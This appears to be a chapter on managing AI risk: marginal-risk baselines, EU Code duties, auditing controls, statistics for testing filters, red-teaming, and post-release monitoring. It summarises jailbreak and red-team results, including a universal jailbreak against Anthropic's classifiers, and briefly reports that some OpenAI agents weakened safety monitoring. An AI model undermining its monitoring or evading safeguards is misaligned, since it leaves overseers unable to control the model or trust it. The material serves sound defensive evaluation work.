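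The company could also combine the options, using the database where it can and the filtered model for the remaining 300,000 questions. If the filtered model's error rate of 0.03% holds for those questions, the combination gives 70 + 90 = 160 unsafe answers and costs at most $85,000. At a q of 0.1%, it is better value than A because it prevents 210 more unsafe answers than B, at no more than $286 each. But the questions that a database can't answer are probably harder. If all 300 of A's unsafe answers fall among them, the combination gives 370 unsafe answers, and the company would do better with A alone.

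To estimate q, the company could follow up with 10,000 of the people it turned away and ask pharmacists to judge the advice those people found. The pharmacists should find about two unsafe cases if the lower rate is correct and about ten if the higher rate is, which is usually enough to tell the rates apart. If the true rate is close to 0.077%, a sample of this size won't show whether A or B is safer, but the two options then do about equal harm, so the company can choose the cheaper one.

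The totals count only unsafe advice, so they leave out people who stop looking for an answer after a refusal. For example, someone who can't find out whether a painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets may stop taking the tablets.

### Comparing AI with an existing process

The alternative to an AI system is often the process it would replace, and nobody may know how safe that process is. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose *MARIA*, a framework for such cases. They point out that the correct outcomes may be expensive to establish, slow to emerge or impossible to know, and that people consider some long-standing systems safe only by convention.

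*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through an example in which AI helps to evaluate bids for a contract, a job that people had done without it. It defines the added risk as

R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

where R covers several kinds of risk, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost. The difference may therefore have no clear sign, for instance if the new process is fairer but leaks more data. The paper takes the human process as an accepted standard that needs no further justification. That is reasonable if someone once examined the process. If the officials have favoured firms they know for years, software that does no worse will pass the comparison and preserve the problem.

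### General-purpose models

MANAGE 1.1 suits a system with one purpose. A general-purpose model has no single non-AI alternative because it does many tasks, such as translating letters, writing code and explaining tax forms. A developer could fairly object that nobody would replace a whole chat service with a drug database, which covers only one of its uses.

The comparison still works if the company makes it one use at a time. The company can compare the model with the database on medication questions, a professional translator on contracts, and a search engine on opening hours. It can start with uses that are both common and dangerous, and it can withdraw the model from one use and keep it for the rest, as in option B. Deployers will often find this easier than developers will. For example, the firm with the hospital dosing tool knows exactly what its tool is for and can test the model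 against a fixed formula.

But users may mix different types of question, for example by asking the service to translate a leaflet and then asking whether they can double the dose. If the service fails to recognise 5% of medication questions, 50,000 a month will still reach the model. If 0.2% of the model's answers to these are unsafe, it will give 100 unsafe answers a month, more than the database gives in total.

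Other dangers don't come from any use that the company offers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, noticed that its model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. No non-AI product can replace a use that nobody intended, so developers facing a danger like this have to compare designs, mitigations or forms of release. Many also compare their model with those already available.

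### Whether a model adds risk if similar ones exist

A model's marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess marginal risk for models with public weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps: specify the threat, assess the existing risk and defences, present evidence of the risk open models add, judge how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

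*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on whether models create marginal risks, meaning risks beyond those society knows from earlier technologies such as search engines. The second draft of NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, also emphasises marginal risk.

It is sensible to consider how much risk a model adds to what already exists. If a model explains how to pick a lock no better than a library book does, blocking the explanation will prevent few burglaries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers should express the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then the risk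 they add, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates existing harm from added harm, and finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold.

The dispute is mainly about using other companies' AI models as the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they name Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

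1. A model that people can already use gives the same dangerous help, and its safeguards are no stronger.
2. People who want that help know about the other model and can easily switch to it.
3. Having both models is no more useful to them than having one.
4. Releasing the new model, or weakening its safeguards, therefore adds little harm.
5. A developer is responsible only for the harm it adds.
6. The developer may therefore go ahead.

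The first premise is hard to verify. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and a company knows far less about its rivals' models and safeguards. The result also depends on which rival the company chooses for comparison. US and UK government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on a simulated 32-step attack. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. But K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another open model, so it gave people a more capable model to download even though it didn't advance the frontier. K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits in these tests. If a stronger closed model refuses such requests, its existence is weak evidence that K3 is harmless.

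The second and third premises can be false. Williams and colleagues point out that a criminal may know only the more famous model, or may find an open model too difficult to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either one alone.

Even if all three premises hold, step 4 doesn't follow for accidents, which increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival chat service has no filter and gives unsafe medication answers at a rate of 0.2%. If the company in the example switches off the filter in option A, its own unsafe answers rise from 300 to 2,000, and the rival's unsafe answers don't offset this increase. The argument works better for a company that hasn't launched yet. If all its future users would otherwise ask the rival, launching without a filter leaves the total at 2,000 unsafe answers. The mistake is using a baseline suited to the launch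 decision for a decision about the filter.

Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

Step 5 is a moral claim, and the hardest part of the argument to defend. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. With only two developers, it would be 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. If each developer is responsible only for the risk it adds, no one is responsible for most of the risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of the operators liable.

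Meta's framework has a similar gap. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both stay below the threshold, because each could enable the scenario without the other.

*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems, and compares developers to poorly secured laboratories that study dangerous viruses. One reader replied that developers justify their work by saying that they improve the odds of a good outcome, not that they add little risk. That may be true of their reasons for building models at all, but it doesn't explain the clauses that allow them to weaken safeguards.

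Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to add 5% to the risk from those before it, the total can nearly double after 14 releases, even though each release stays within the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons between successive open-weight releases a slippery slope. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers' baselines currently range from human performance to their own previous model.

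A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, avoids this problem because the increases stay visible. European transport regulation instead requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so a company has to match good practice and can't justify its system by comparing it with the worst operator's. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival it cites partly achieves this, but it still compares OpenAI with a developer that has weak safeguards.

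#### Marginal risk in the EU rules

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also compares models with one another. It doesn't require a signatory to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Marginal-risk reasoning is most plausible here, because few thieves would steal a model worse than one they could download. But each time a stronger open model is released, other companies can become exempt from protecting some of their own models.

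The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the signatory need not give outside evaluators access to it after release. The conditions are much stricter than a simple comparison with a careless competitor's model. The signatory must know the reference model well, foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, and find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

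*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is conceptually mistaken because it excludes risks that are about equally high in older models, however much harm they do.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The next day, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had removed security-related data from the general training material and the reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

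Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Maier explains that the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

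| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would have gained over K3. The released model fails twice as often as the uncut version but still solves four tasks in five. The removal is a weak way to make a model harmless, but it did more to reduce marginal risk, because the uncut version would have outperformed DeepSeek's open model and the released one doesn't.

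The scores are hard to carry over to other tests. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's benchmark, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK evaluators found it couldn't run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks on a different benchmark.

Some of the lost ability would have been useful. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews, and finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The model seems to have kept its ordinary coding ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But that score is for the released model alone, so we can't tell from it whether the model would have done better without the cuts.

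Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the host of a closed model can screen requests and ban users, while Moonshot can't do either on copies that run on other people's machines, so K3.1 Pro could pose more risk than a closed model of equal ability. Someone could also train the missing skills back in. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't establish how much harm may follow once others modify the model.

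The company could have planned to keep the weights private for longer, which the Code of Practice also lists as a possible mitigation. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the model's cyber abilities. Delay disadvantages defenders who can't send their code to an outside service. But the developer can end the delay whenever it likes, while releasing the weights is irreversible.

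### Replacing a measure on the Code's list

The Code lets signatories replace the mitigations it lists with their own, but sets stricter conditions for security mitigations than for safety mitigations. The listed safety mitigations, which include filtering training data, are only examples, so signatories may choose others that are appropriate. Security mitigations protect models against theft and unauthorised access. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may depart from a listed security mitigation, for instance because of how its organisation or computer systems work, but it must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice in its Model Report.

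A company can replace a listed measure with a different one only if the replacement achieves the same objective. Suppose a listed measure is meant to stop both outsiders and employees from copying a model's weights. If the company instead moves the weights to a machine with no internet connection, that stops most outsiders, but an employee with a key to the room can still copy them. The replacement is acceptable only if the company adds something to stop the employee, such as a lock that two people have to open together.

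Recital (f) of the Code encourages such replacements. It says that if providers can demonstrate equal or better safety or security by more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance and consider adopting it. This gives companies a reason to look for more efficient safeguards, like the classifiers that Anthropic redesigned to use less computing power. But demonstrating that a new measure is as good as the old one can require extensive testing. If testers try 20 times to steal a dummy file and fail every time, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 14%, since a measure that lets 14% of attempts through would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time. The company would need many more attempts, or a good explanation of why the new measure should work as well as the old one.

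## Putting measures into operation and testing them

A mitigation can be planned but not installed, installed but not operating as designed, or operating as designed but not reducing harm.

### Four states of a mitigation

Starting on 3 March, the filter in the plan entry should stop 900 wrong doses a month across all users. If the engineers switch it on for the website that day but overlook the phone app, which handles 40% of the questions, it will stop only about 540 a month.

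A filter may still not work as designed after engineers add it to an app. For example, to keep the service fast, they may have set the filter to let an answer through if the check takes longer than two seconds. On busy evenings, many checks would take longer than that, and users would get unchecked answers even though the filter is on.

A filter can withhold every answer it should and still not reduce the harm. For example, the leaflet that replaces a withheld answer may give children's doses by weight, and a father who doesn't know his daughter's weight may guess and give her too much. In their monthly sample, the pharmacists would count this as a success, because the service itself gave no wrong dose.

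MANAGE 2 covers the first two states, since it calls for strategies that are planned and implemented. MANAGE 2.2 goes slightly further and calls for mechanisms that are "in place and applied". There, NIST suggests that organisations document, among other things, what they did to reduce the potential for harm. A company could do this by describing its filter without giving any evidence that the filter works.

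The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more demanding. When signatories evaluate a model, they must consider how far their mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective.

### How auditors test a control

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether a control is well designed and whether it worked throughout a period. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, calls for auditors to test both. They test the design by checking whether the control would prevent or detect serious errors if competent people operated it as prescribed. They test its operation by checking whether it works as designed and whether the people running it have the authority and skill to do so. For example, a rule that two managers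 must sign every large payment is well designed, but it did not work throughout the year if one of them signed blank forms before going on holiday in August.

The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce. Asking staff produces the least and is never enough by itself. Watching them work produces more, followed by inspecting documents and then performing the control again, which produces the most.

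The company can test its filter by sending known wrong doses through the live service. Suppose it chooses 20 that the filter has always caught and submits them at random times each day. If the two-second limit lets 10% of answers past unchecked, the chance that at least one gets through on a given day is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a script submits all 20 at six in the morning, when the service is quiet, the test will probably never reveal the fault.

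Auditors get more evidence from testing a control over a longer period. If someone switches the filter off for a week in March, about 210 more wrong doses will reach users, but an inspector who visits on 3 April will find it working. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is another reason to keep checking that a control is still running.

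According to the PCAOB, a control can be effective even if it occasionally fails, and auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than that it does. Both points apply to AI safeguards, but the test of a control's design is harder to carry over. It is easy to see how a second signature makes fraud more difficult, but nobody can read the millions of numbers in a filter model and work out which wrong doses it will miss. The company has to run the filter on examples and count how many wrong doses it misses.

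### The Code's list of safety mitigations

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations throughout a model's life. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or a fine-tuning attack, in which someone trains the model further to remove its safeguards. Signatories must also take into account how they release the model. The table lists the Code's eight example mitigations, with illustrations and an assessment of what happens to each if anyone can download the weights.

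| Mitigation in the Code | Illustration | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Leaving out texts on weapons | Remains in effect until someone trains the material back in |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs | The filter for wrong doses | Users can run the model without it |
| Changing the model's behaviour | Training it to refuse some requests | Users can train the refusals away |
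| Staging access | Admitting pharmacists first | Ends when the weights are published |
| Giving other parties tools | An interaction checker for firms that build on the model | Works for those who choose to use it |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | A proof that no dose exceeds a limit | May not hold once someone modifies the model |
| Making groups of AI agents safer | An identifier that an agent shows to a pharmacy's ordering system | Users may be able to remove it |
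| Other emerging techniques | Making the model's reasoning readable, or stopping it from subverting other safeguards | Depends on the technique |

The Code doesn't define "sufficiently" robust, but it ties the breadth and depth of testing to how much the decision to accept a risk depends on the mitigation. For example, a signatory has to test a weapons filter thoroughly if the filter is the only thing that makes the risk acceptable, but a light test is enough if the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon even with no safeguards.

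In the Model Report, the signatory must compare the model's risk when mitigations are in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. The signatory must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour may make such behaviour harder to identify later. A developer's tests could then find fewer problems even if the model's behaviour had not improved.

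### Testing duties in Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, both to find the most appropriate measures for managing risk and to ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and comply with the Act's requirements. Providers must test during development as appropriate, and always before a system goes on the market or into service. They may also test in real-world conditions, under separate rules.

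Providers must define their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For the hospital dosing tool, the metric could be the share of doses that differ from a pharmacist's by more than 10%, and the threshold could be 0.5%.

Article 9 doesn't specify how certain the firm has to be that it meets its threshold. One error in 200 tests is an observed rate of 0.5%, but with so few tests the true rate could be above 2%. The firm should therefore also decide beforehand how many tests to run.

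### What the numbers from a test mean

The filter in option A of the earlier comparison covers all types of unsafe medication answer. Suppose it catches 340 of 400 unsafe answers in a test, a rate of 85%. Another 400 answers would give a slightly different result, so the company should report a range. The usual approximation for a 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of answers tested. Here it gives 0.85 ± 0.035, or about 81.5% to 88.5%. Of the 2,000 unsafe answers a month, between 230 and 370 would get through. The difference matters for the choice between options, because the database in option B led to 370 unsafe answers if people who were turned away got unsafe advice elsewhere at a rate of 0.1%. At the top of its range, the filtered model is no safer than the database, and it costs more.

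The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 400 test answers contain the three types of error in their usual proportions.

| Type of error | In the test | Caught | Unsafe answers a month | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 240 | 228 (95%) | 1,200 | 60 |
| Drug interaction | 120 | 102 (85%) | 600 | 90 |
| Unsafe in pregnancy | 40 | 10 (25%) | 200 | 150 |
| Total | 400 | 340 (85%) | 2,000 | 300 |

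Half of the unsafe answers that get through concern pregnancy, though pregnancy accounted for only a tenth of the original errors. The test included only 40 unsafe answers about pregnancy, so the true share that gets through could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. The company would need to collect more of these answers to know how bad the problem is.

#### False alarms

A filter also flags some safe answers. If this one flags 1% of the 998,000 safe answers, a month looks like this:

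| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Safe answers | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,680 | 988,320 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,700 of the 11,680 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The filter wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers, but safe answers outnumber unsafe ones 499 to 1, so most flags are false alarms.

A company can easily overestimate the share of a filter's flags that will be right in real use if it tests the filter on equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers. With 400 of each, the filter would flag 340 unsafe answers and four safe ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. That share would be lower in real use because unsafe answers are far rarer.

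Whether it is enough for 15% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. If the user sees the official leaflet instead, a false alarm does little harm. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each flagged answer, the reviews take about 390 hours a month, which is more than two full-time jobs. Half of the flags would be correct only if the filter flagged no more than about 0.17% of safe answers. Engineers can usually reach that rate by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more unsafe answers.

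#### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the engineers improve the filter and it catches all 300 unsafe answers in a new test. If the filter still missed 1% of unsafe answers, the chance of it catching 300 in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, the filter would let through about 20 unsafe answers a month.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that the filter misses fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

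The same rule makes it hard to show that a system is safe for a small group. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If infants receive 2% of a hospital's prescriptions, a test on 5,000 typical prescriptions includes only 100 for infants. Even if the dosing tool gets all 100 right, its error rate for infants could be as high as 3%. The firm should include extra infant prescriptions in the test.

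All these calculations assume that the test answers resemble those in real use and that the engineers didn't adjust the filter to fit the test answers. If they tried 20 versions on the same 400 answers and kept the best, its score would probably be too high. Someone should keep a separate set of test answers that the engineers never see.

### Testing against people who want the safeguard to fail

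Testing a safeguard on a random sample of questions works well for accidents, because a parent asking about cough syrup isn't trying to get past the filter. It works less well for attackers, who look for the rare question that gets through. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, independently each time, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse whatever worked and share it with others.

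Developers therefore use red teams, groves of testers who try to defeat a safeguard as an attacker would. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* places such tests in a process of five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and ideally against whom and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards the system will use.
3. Gather and document evidence that they are effective.
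4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks", which a red team can test. For the second step, the institute distinguishes between safeguards that stop people with access from getting harmful outputs, safeguards that keep dangerous people from getting access, and safeguards that maintain the other two kinds. For the third step, it recommends having outsiders gather the evidence or check the evidence the developer has gathered.

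The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives more detailed, voluntary guidance on how to run the tests. NIST accepted comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025. The draft recommends comparing the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting a difficult task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving any terms of service that would hinder the team.

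Red teams can't build a real weapon to prove that a safeguard failed, so they often work on a harmless substitute task. The guidance requires the substitute to be at least as easy as the real task. Otherwise, testers might fail at the substitute even though an attacker could succeed at the real task.

The guidance also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. Comparing the first two results shows how much the safeguards contribute. If the red team fails even without safeguards, either the model or the team is weak at the task, and the result doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Developers should record each exercise's goal, the team's expertise, time, resources and access, and how far it got, because "red-teaming" could mean an afternoon's work by two employees or two months' work by specialists.

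Neither institute sets a threshold that safeguards must meet in testing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says safeguards are often brittle and few techniques exist for evaluating them under real-world conditions. It recommends having evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, testing again after adding another safeguard, and leaving a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain.

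#### Published results

Anthropic published tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, and the results depended heavily on the kind of test. In one test, the company ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts against one of its Claude models. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, 4.4% did, with a sampling error of only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

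Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the system was meant to block. Of the 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question. The 4.4% figure accurately measured how the classifiers handled those 10,000 attempts, but it couldn't show whether a determined person would find a method that wasn't among them.

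An earlier prototype had done better. None of its 183 active testers found one method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't sensibly have put it into use. Its result was weak evidence about the more permissive versions that followed, so a developer that loosens a filter after a successful test has to test it again.

Outsiders can also test safeguards without a developer's help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how well frontier models resist widely accessible jailbreaks when asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some systems resisted the types of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous weaknesses, and results varied widely by provider and subject. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard that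 several frontier models do not yet meet. It would require developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a set list of readily available jailbreaks.

If a publicly available attack method works on a model, the model's safeguards are inadequate against even casual attackers. A result showing that the model resists every method on the list is less informative, because the model may still fail against a new one.

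### From a test result to a lower risk

A red team can measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard, but not how many attacks the safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use red-team results to estimate the number of attacks prevented. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get for each amount of time spent. The developer tests some safeguards separately. For example, it doesn't ban testers for suspicious requests, but it adds the delay a ban would have caused to their times.

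The developer then estimates how the safeguards would affect novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes a novice 20 weeks without the model and eight weeks with an unprotected version. The red team's results suggest getting past the safeguards would add nine weeks.

| Situation | Weeks needed | People willing to spend that long |
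|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 25 |
| Model without safeguards | 8 | 100 |
| Model with safeguards | 8 + 9 = 17 | 30 |

If everyone who persists is equally likely to succeed, the unprotected model adds the equivalent of 75 serious attempts and the protected one adds five. The safeguards remove 70 of the 75, even though every safeguard can be defeated. If getting past them took more than 12 weeks, the model would save an attacker no time.

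The last column is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody can observe how long would-be attackers are willing to work, so the developer has to survey experts. If 60 people rather than 30 were willing to spend 17 weeks, the safeguards would remove only 40 of the 75 additional attempts, even with the same red-team results.

Clymer and colleagues list other assumptions the developer must defend. The red-teamers must be more capable on average than the novices, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the live service, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The developer must also keep testing after release and be able to correct a problem before the risk passes its limit, which the example assumes will take a month. A separate claim is that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective. A red team testing the chat service's website could fail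 to discover, for example, that the phone app has no filter.

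## Revising the strategy after release

A company can carry out its strategy as planned and still find, a few months after release, that the risk has risen above its limit. Tests before release cover the model, its users and its attackers as they are at the time, and all three change later.

### Why an adequate strategy stops working

A change in who uses the service, which is a form of drift, can raise the error rate even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that 80% of the questions in the medication example concern adults and 20% concern children, and that 0.1% of the answers about adults and 0.6% of those about children are unsafe. The overall rate is then the original 0.2%. If a parenting magazine recommends the service and the share of questions about children rises to 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.3%. The company would not discover this by repeating its launch tests, because the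 old questions would still give a rate of 0.2%, so it has to sample current questions.

The developer may also update the model or give it tools. Suppose the chat service gains the ability to order medicines. Previously, a wrong dose caused harm only if a user acted on it. Now the model can place the order itself, so the average harm per error (h in the formula N × p × h) goes up. The filter may also miss errors in orders, because it checks only the model's answers.

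Attacks also improve. In the earlier misuse example, a novice would need eight weeks with an unprotected model, and safeguards added nine more. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, those nine weeks may shrink to a day, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

Unforeseen risks are the hardest to handle because no test or monthly count covers them. Companies often learn about them from a complaint, a news report or an accident.

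### Monitoring a system and switching it off

MANAGE 2.2 calls for mechanisms to sustain the value of a deployed system, chiefly regular monitoring and feedback from users and affected groups. MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to a previously unknown risk, and MANAGE 2.4 covers taking a system out of use. Under MANAGE 4, organisations carry out a monitoring plan, use what they learn to improve the system, and tell affected people about errors.

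Known and unknown risks need different kinds of monitoring. Pharmacists can count wrong doses in a sample because they know what to look for. To find new problems, a company needs something more open, such as a complaint form with a free-text box, and someone to read the responses. NIST also advises organisations to share near misses and attack patterns with incident databases and with others that run similar systems. Firms that build on another company's model should monitor that model too, since the developer may change it.

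NIST gives five examples of when an organisation may need to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system or part of it:

- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The feasible mitigations fall short of laws, norms or standards.
- Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and the organisation cannot find or install a feasible mitigation in time.

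NIST doesn't define "in time." The time allowed should depend on how quickly the harm accumulates and how bad it is. A two-week wait for a repair may be tolerable if the fault gives one person a day an upset stomach, but not if it could kill someone.

Bypassing part of a system is often enough. The medication plan, for example, falls back on the official leaflet for dose questions only. It authorizes the on-call engineer to do this, so that nobody who notices a problem at night has to wait for the head of product.

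After switching off a component, an organisation should preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, look for the root cause, and review how its own procedures worked. Preservation should come first, because if engineers overwrite a faulty filter before saving a copy, nobody can reproduce the fault later. NIST also recommends setting criteria for returning repaired components to use, and retiring but preserving any that cannot meet the criteria.

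NIST suggests keeping one database of errors, near misses and incidents, with the date and number of reports, and another of changes to the system. Comparing the two can help a team find the causes of problems. For example, if reports of wrong doses jump on 12 May and the second database lists a model update on 11 May, the team can check that update first.

### One revision of the medication plan

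According to the plan entry for wrong doses, the filter does not recognise drugs approved after 1 January. Suppose a new weekly tablet goes on sale in late May, and users ask 20,000 questions about it in June. The model gives the weekly dose as a daily one in 2.5% of its answers. The filter catches none of these errors, so the service gives 500 wrong doses a month on top of the 300 that the head of product has accepted.

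The June sample of 10,000 answers contains eight wrong doses, above the limit of six. Five of the eight concern the new tablet, which accounts for only 2% of questions. If all questions were equally likely to produce a wrong dose, the chance of so many of them concerning the tablet would be less than one in a million. The pharmacists would expect the other three even with a working filter.

On 2 July the on-call engineer replaces the answers to all dose questions with leaflet text, as the plan requires. If 400,000 questions a month concern doses, this affects about 13,000 users a day, most of whom would have received a safe answer. The pharmacists identify the tablet on 4 July, and the head of product restores the filtered answers for every other drug.

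The company was somewhat lucky to find the problem in June. At a rate of 800 wrong doses per million answers, a sample of 10,000 answers contains seven or more wrong doses only about 69% of the time. The company could have found the problem sooner. A community pharmacist reported the error through the feedback form on 9 June, but nobody passed her message on. In the 23 days before the engineer acted, the service gave about 380 more wrong doses for this tablet.

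A filter update that stopped 75% of the new errors would still leave 125 a month. That would bring the total to 425, more than the head of product has accepted, so the company changes the measure as well as the software.

| Part of the plan | Before | From 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved since the filter's last update | The model answers, and the filter does not recognise them | Users see the leaflet until the filter passes a test on that drug |
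| Test before the model answers | None for individual drugs | Pharmacists read 3,000 answers that users did not see, and the filter lets no wrong dose through |
| Reports from outside | Staff read them when they have time | The chief pharmacist receives them within one working day |
| Seven or more wrong doses in a sample | All dose questions go to the leaflet | Only one drug's questions do, if the other drugs account for six or fewer |

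Passing this test would suggest that the new tablet leads to fewer than about 20 wrong doses a month.

The plan already mentioned the filter's blind spot, so this risk was not unknown in the sense of MANAGE 2.3. But the company had not decided what to do when a new drug came out. For each constraint, a plan should state the condition under which it starts to matter, so that staff can recognize when that happens.

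### Reviews and updates under the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has more detailed rules on when a strategy needs revision. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release to check that the systemic risks are still acceptable and to learn when the Model Report needs an update. Signatories that run their own products on the model must monitor it in those products too.

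The Code's example methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A developer that publishes its weights has to rely heavily on outside sources like these.

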